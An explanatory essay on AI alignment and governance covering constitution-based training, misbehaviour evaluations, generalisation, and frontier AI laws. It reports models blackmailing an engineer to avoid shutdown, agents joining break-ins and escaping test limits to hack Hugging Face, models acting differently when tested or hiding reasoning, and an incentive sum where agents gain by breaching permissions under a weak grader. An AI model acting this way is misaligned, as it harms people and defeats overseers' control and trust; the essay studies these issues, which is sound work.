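Researchers can deliberately make a problem easier to understand. Anthropic's best-known test of misbehaviour put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of its alignment-science team said in an interview with Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

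### The case for leaving values until later

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a narrower aim, known as intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user prefers them to oranges is still aligned in this sense, since it is trying to buy what the user wants. This definition leaves open what the user ought to want, so a society with such assistants could keep arguing about values, with their help, before anyone had built the answers into a machine.

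The approach also appeals to people who take philosophy seriously. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, proposes a four-step plan that starts with getting an AI system to follow instructions when it has no real chance of successfully going rogue. The larger goal is to prevent it from going rogue when it does have that chance.

Intent alignment postpones many questions about values, but developers face some from the start. For example, a user may sincerely want help tracking a former partner who has moved away to escape him. A developer must choose between the user's wishes and the former partner's safety when deciding whether to train the assistant to refuse. The gambler's assistant raises another question, because "what the user wants" has several meanings. Still, developers can answer these questions without a theory of the good life, which is a good reason not to delay technical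 work until philosophers agree.

Another objection is that people probably won't agree about values. Gabriel accepts that moral disagreement will persist, and suggests looking for principles that people with different moral views could each endorse as fair. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people disagree about fairness too. But developers can't stay neutral by avoiding the question, since training a chatbot on average ratings also favors some values over others. Disagreement is a better reason to choose targets that developers can revise later, and to avoid hiding a fixed exchange rate between incommensurable values in a reward function, than it is to avoid reflection.

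Engineers may also complain that reflection gives them nothing to test. OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (2026), "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Having a good measure does help a great deal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its benchmark scores. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help.

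This result supports the engineers' complaint, since a benchmark turned a vague aim into a score that a machine could improve. But if AI agents can reduce any failure that has a benchmark, more of people's work will be deciding which failures deserve one. The agents could reduce flattery because someone had already decided that it was a fault and worked out how to recognize it.

### Turning a constitution into training material

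Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the clearest example of developers putting reflection on values to technical use. The long version, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons, but mostly describes the character and judgement Anthropic hopes Claude will have and explains why. For example, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the present stage of AI development, and to put this ahead even of its broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it. How far an agent should trust its own values is a philosophical question, and Anthropic's answer has an obvious engineering use.

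A document like the constitution has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Kutasov and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. One is to have Claude write a large, varied collection of texts, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, in which people discuss the constitution, sometimes critically. The collection also includes fiction about AI systems that behave well. Developers train a model on these texts in much the same way as on the rest of its training text, before it learns to hold conversations.

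The other way is to train the model on conversations in which it advises someone with an ethical problem. Claude draws principles from the constitution, invents a situation that tests each one, answers the user, and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. In one conversation, a security architect at an electricity grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The limit is 10 per cent, set after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to name a new figure. It suggests letting the defences act immediately when the action is easy to reverse, and keeping human approval for anything that could cause a serious blackout.

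### Does teaching reasons work?

Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect on three fictional tests that gave a model the chance to advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. They compared the advice conversations with the obvious remedy of training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI system refrains from such acts. The figures are Claude Sonnet 4's averages across the three tests.

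| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the two rows with 30 million tokens showed an AI system behaving well, but in the second row the system was more likely to think through its obligations because the researchers had given it extra instructions to do so. They removed those instructions before training. The advice conversations matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in those conversations and the model only talks about it.

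Training on the advice also helped more outside the three tests. The model trained on it had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. The risk of training on test-like cases is that it can produce an excellent score without fixing the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

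Together, the constitution texts and stories also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in models that afterwards received only ordinary conversational training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In further experiments with smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Most of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which did not prepare them to act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap is why portrayals of evil AI could influence the models. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits both this explanation and the learned-character theory.

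The results are good evidence that giving reasons works better than giving only examples of good conduct. They are weaker evidence for the particular values in the constitution, because the experiments did not test an equally thoughtful document with different values. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what made the stories work. They wrote many of them to show a mentally healthy AI that sets boundaries and stays calm, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well. But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrites its answer in light of the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

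### How far do the lessons carry?

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment, in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026). As AI systems become more capable, they meet situations less like those in their training.

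*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a paper from OpenAI, reports a negative result with a similar method. OpenAI researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. The Anthropic documents were about one named character with detailed values, and later training reinforced that character. This may be why their effect lasted, but the method may also work only under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

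The hacking incidents of 2026 are a harder test than either company's experiments. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of runs. Yet some of these models took part in the break-ins. These findings are compatible because a model can learn excellent reasons for not harming people and still fail to notice, or avoid noticing, that they apply. The blackmail scenario and the conversations about ethical problems both contain an obvious moral choice. In the hacking exercises, attacking something was the assignment, and the moral question was whether the target was real, which Mythos 5 kept denying.

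### Which decisions can reflection change?

Reflection on values can change what developers train an agent to do. A developer who has thought about what makes a good security tester will reward an agent for staying within its permissions as well as for finding the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise. The developer might also aim for a decision rule like Grietzer's, which scores the act itself as well as its results. But suppose an agent finds the flag 60 per cent of the time if it stays within its permissions and 90 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If finding the flag earns 1 point and exceeding permissions loses half a point, the agent averages 0.6 points by staying within them and 0.4 by exceeding them, so an agent that only maximises its expected score would also stay within them.

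| How many breaches the grader detects | Average score within bounds | Average score out of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Training will favour an agent that stays within bounds if the grader catches every breach, but an agent that breaches them if the grader catches only half, even though the developer's values are the same in both cases. By thinking about values, the developer can learn that breaches matter, and perhaps roughly how much, but can't detect them.

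Reflection on values can also change the training material, as the constitution did, though developers control less of what a model learns from that material than they might expect. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from another model's responses and picked up a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. Removing the examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses stopped the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. The choice of model also mattered to Kutasov and colleagues, who had Sonnet 4 write the advice conversations because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave.

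Reflection on values is probably easiest to apply when developers choose what to evaluate. A test of whether an agent completes its task will not show whether it asked for permission, so someone has to think to check for that. The advice experiments suggest keeping some tests well away from anything in the training material, so that a good score is still informative.

Other questions depend on how training works, regardless of what its designers value. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in the hope of replacing arguments about this with measurements. Developers also need to know whether a model has internalized the reasons it can recite. Models trained on the constitution still answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what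 the model itself believed. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for checking this, because Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Even if a developer writes the best possible case for honesty, someone still has to find the places in training where dishonesty earns a higher score.

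## Should reflection on values inform the governance of AI?

A developer can act on a judgement about values without being able to define it precisely. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a company needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it, and a court needs to be able to decide whether the company broke it. Lawmakers therefore tend to base rules on things they can count.

### Rules with measurable triggers

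Two American states have passed laws of this kind for companies that train the most powerful AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Both laws cover general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and both put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Three imaginary companies would have these duties:

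| Company | Operations used in training | Last year's revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report serious incidents |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents |
| C | 0.9 × 10^26 | $600 million | None under these laws |

The thresholds exclude Company C even if better methods have made its model more dangerous than A's. They are proxies for danger, and politics helped to set them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) does require a state department to advise each year on whether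 to update the definitions, taking into account how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

These rules are enforceable. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer defines the thresholds in that framework, including when a model's capabilities count as dangerous.

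Legislators had to make value judgments even when they set numerical thresholds. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Either figure is enough, so legislators did not have to decide how much property damage is equivalent to a death. But an incident that injured 40 people and caused $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold, and legislators could not have determined by measurement where to set them. The laws also cover cyberattacks that a model carries out with no "meaningful human oversight", a phrase with no numerical definition, so regulators and courts will have to decide what is meaningful.

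The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents under either law. The definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Anthropic described no harm that serious and found no attempt at concealment. It published the incidents anyway, though a law with these triggers would not have required it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A House of Commons committee chair asked the British minister for AI, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

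### A principle without a measure

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement based on the value that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the proposal, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI is a force for good. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" based on this proposal in November 2027. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

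There is no agreed way to measure human control over AI. In one hypothetical office, a person approves all 10,000 actions that AI agents take in an eight-hour day, with less than three seconds for each. In another, agents act without approval, but an engineer reads a sample of their work and can stop them within a minute. A rule that counted approvals would favour the first office, although the second may have more human control.

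The word "always" is also a problem. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods and that nobody can yet show dependably that they would hold up on more capable systems. A government that read the principle strictly might therefore have to ban such systems, but a loose reading could let it sign without changing anything. AISI plans to publish proposed standards for discussion, which may bring these readings closer together.

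Unlike a threshold, a principle applies to company C's model as much as to any other, and it gives legislators a reason to change a threshold that no longer identifies dangerous systems. But a regulator can't fine a company for breaking a principle until someone has decided what counts as breaking it.

### When tests stop working

Once officials have chosen a measure, developers learn what it is. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that this makes Goodhart's law especially hard to escape in AI. Teachers who teach to the test have to study it and change their lessons, but an AI system can adapt to a benchmark directly during training. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending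 it.

The usual response is to write a harder test. Gasser and colleagues think this is necessary but want regulators to study why the old test failed as well. They would have every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works, and they propose a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. One way to do that is to compare test results with what happens after release, as in this invented example:

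| | Incidents per million tasks, models that passed | Incidents per million tasks, models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the test | 2 | 10 |
| Third year | 8 | 9 |

By the third year, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, even if more models pass than ever. A regulator could discover this only with data on ordinary incidents. The two American laws will supply little of this data, because they require reports only of very serious incidents. Gasser and colleagues cite a US government report from March 2026 that found monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

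Gasser and colleagues want regulators to use several measures that limit one another, instead of a single score. An employer might check whether a hiring system picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on new kinds of applicant. They accept that somebody has to decide which measure matters more when the measures conflict, and they would build that judgement into oversight. If a platform's AI system learned to hold people's attention by stirring up controversy, a panel of engineers, outside researchers and affected users would ask who was being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

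This is a practical way to bring reflection on values into governance, but it has drawbacks. If a test expires before anyone agrees on a replacement, developers may face no test at all. The panel's members will disagree, and a company could choose members who suit it. Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't yet work the way they recommend.

### The case for better instruments

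Advocates of measurement draw a different lesson from history, that governments often fail to regulate because they cannot measure well enough. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging from space revealed which sites were responsible. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union requires imported fossil fuels to meet satellite-verified standards. Fuel-economy rules likewise depended on the chassis dynamometer, which simulates road resistance so that tests are repeatable.

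On this view, a legal duty to test AI systems is hard to enforce while developers largely decide how to test their own products. Engineers could help by building shared tests, making evaluation cheaper, and finding ways for auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it. Cheap tests could also change how companies behave even without a law, because customers want assurance and rivals can advertise better results.

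The Volkswagen case supports both sides. The company's software detected when a car was on a dynamometer, and researchers remedied the bad measurement with a better one, exposing the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. But the methane example probably makes measuring AI behaviour look easier than it is, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, while methane is unaffected by a satellite passing overhead.

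Climate regulators knew what to measure because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, and many governments had agreed that they wanted less warming. Nobody has done the equivalent work for human control of AI, and engineers can't build a tool to measure it until someone specifies which kind of control matters. The measurements can then lead people to revise that choice. For example, officials who had settled on human approval as the standard might change their minds after learning that the person approving had three seconds per decision.

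### How strong must the case for action be?

Governments also have to decide how much to do about dangers that nobody has yet observed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad notes that fear of existential risk from AI led to an international summit in 2023 and to SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He says that so much concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and he does not think that instrumental convergence supplies one. The other leading argument, that AI will improve itself explosively, has also faced challenges. In Thorstad's view, doubts about both arguments may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

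Someone can accept much of this and still worry. In an essay on AI and control, Carlsmith calls intense convergence on dangerous power-seeking "one of the weaker bits" of the case for AI risk, yet finds the risk "disturbingly substantial". The usual reply to Thorstad is that precautions can be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely, because the loss would be so large.

To test that reply, let p be the probability of disaster, f the share of that risk a policy removes, q any new risk of an equally bad disaster that the policy creates, L the loss from disaster and C the policy's cost. The expected net gain is

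(p × f − q) × L − C

Setting the cost at 1 gives these results:

| Chance of disaster (p) | Share of risk removed (f) | New risk created (q) | Net gain if L = 10,000 | Net gain if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | none | 9 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 10% | none | 0 | 99 |
| 1% | 1% | none | 0 | 99 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | −1 | −1 |

A large enough possible loss can justify a safety policy even if the loss is unlikely or the policy would reduce the risk only slightly, but the policy must still remove more risk than it creates. This argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the policy lowers the total risk, which a theory about what AI agents will want can't establish. A safety policy might raise the risk, for example, by driving development to places with less oversight or by putting the most powerful systems under the control of one government or company.

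How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Incident reports create little new risk and would help settle how likely disaster is. They are useful even if Thorstad is right, because the laws in California and New York cover models that help people make biological or nuclear weapons, a danger that does not require an AI system to seek power. Thorstad's demand for a stronger argument has much more force against a drastic policy, such as giving a single body permanent control of advanced AI.

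Delay has risks too. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, warns that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly. These two risks are a good reason to prefer early measures that governments can reverse.

### Whose values?

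The British principle does not specify which humans should be in control, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems would satisfy it. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but some G20 governments are not elected.

In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith explained how a common argument about dangerous AI can turn people against each other:

1. Small differences in values matter a great deal once an agent has the power to rearrange the whole world.
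2. So a superintelligent AI system with slightly different values from yours might create a future you would find worthless.
3. Other people's values also differ from yours, so a superintelligent version of your best friend might do the same.
4. So you have a reason to want control of the future yourself.

Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and thinks the first step is doubtful. People's values might also converge on reflection, though he has not heard a good argument that they would. Writers on AI risk often treat humanity as a single team, which makes the third step easy to miss. Carlsmith fears that people who reason this way will ignore the boundaries that let people live together, and that determining the values of later generations could be a kind of tyranny over them.

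Carlsmith's alternative draws on the ways people already handle disagreement. People may use their own gardens in ways their neighbours consider a waste of time, but they may not torture anyone there. Similar norms allow people to change someone's values through rational debate but not through brainwashing. He thinks these norms are part of good ethics and also help agents with different values cooperate.

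The second benefit depends on what the agents want. Suppose three groups have equal chances of winning complete control, which each values at 10, and the losers get nothing. Fighting for control is then worth about 3.3 to each group on average. If each group values a third of the world's resources at 8, because that share would give it most of what it wants, all three do better by sharing. But a group that wants as much as possible of something may value a third of the resources at only 3.3. It gains from sharing only if fighting would cause it losses, so its restraint would have to come from ethics or from other people's power to stop it.

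Pluralism also needs protection from competition. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in "Meditations on Moloch" that whoever sacrifices other values for power tends to win, so unrestrained competition gradually destroys everything else people care about. He proposed putting a single "Gardener" in charge of the universe. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but distrusts the remedy, because history gives good reasons to fear people who want total control. Checks and balances, individual rights and open societies developed partly in response to such people. Carlsmith does not say how much central power each threat would justify risking, which is a hard question for a government that wants both pluralism and safety.

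### A long reflection

Another proposal is to postpone the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that once humanity is reasonably safe from existential catastrophe, it should take time to work out what kind of future would be best, a period known as the long reflection. People would need enough confidence in the general direction before taking any irreversible step, but they would not have to settle every question first.

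The economist Robin Hanson objects that stopping everyone else from going ahead in the meantime would take something like a powerful world government. Humanity would then have to accept a great concentration of power to avoid deciding too early. Waiting would also harm people, such as those who die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Whoever ran the schools, the media or the AI assistants during the reflection could influence its outcome.

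Reflection might not produce agreement, because people could reflect carefully and still settle on different values, as the orthogonality thesis allows for AI agents. In that case, a long reflection could correct factual mistakes, but people would still need to compromise. William MacAskill, one of the main proponents of the long reflection, doubts in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that anything like it will happen, and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

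The approximation is easier to defend than the ideal. Legislators can correct a badly set computing threshold the following year, so they don't need much agreement about values before setting one. By contrast, Burnham calls letting AI systems design their successors without human direction a tipping point, because people might not be able to understand or control what followed. If they could not undo it, unresolved disagreement about values would be a reason to hold off, and it would be hard to justify leaving the choice to whichever company was first able to do it.
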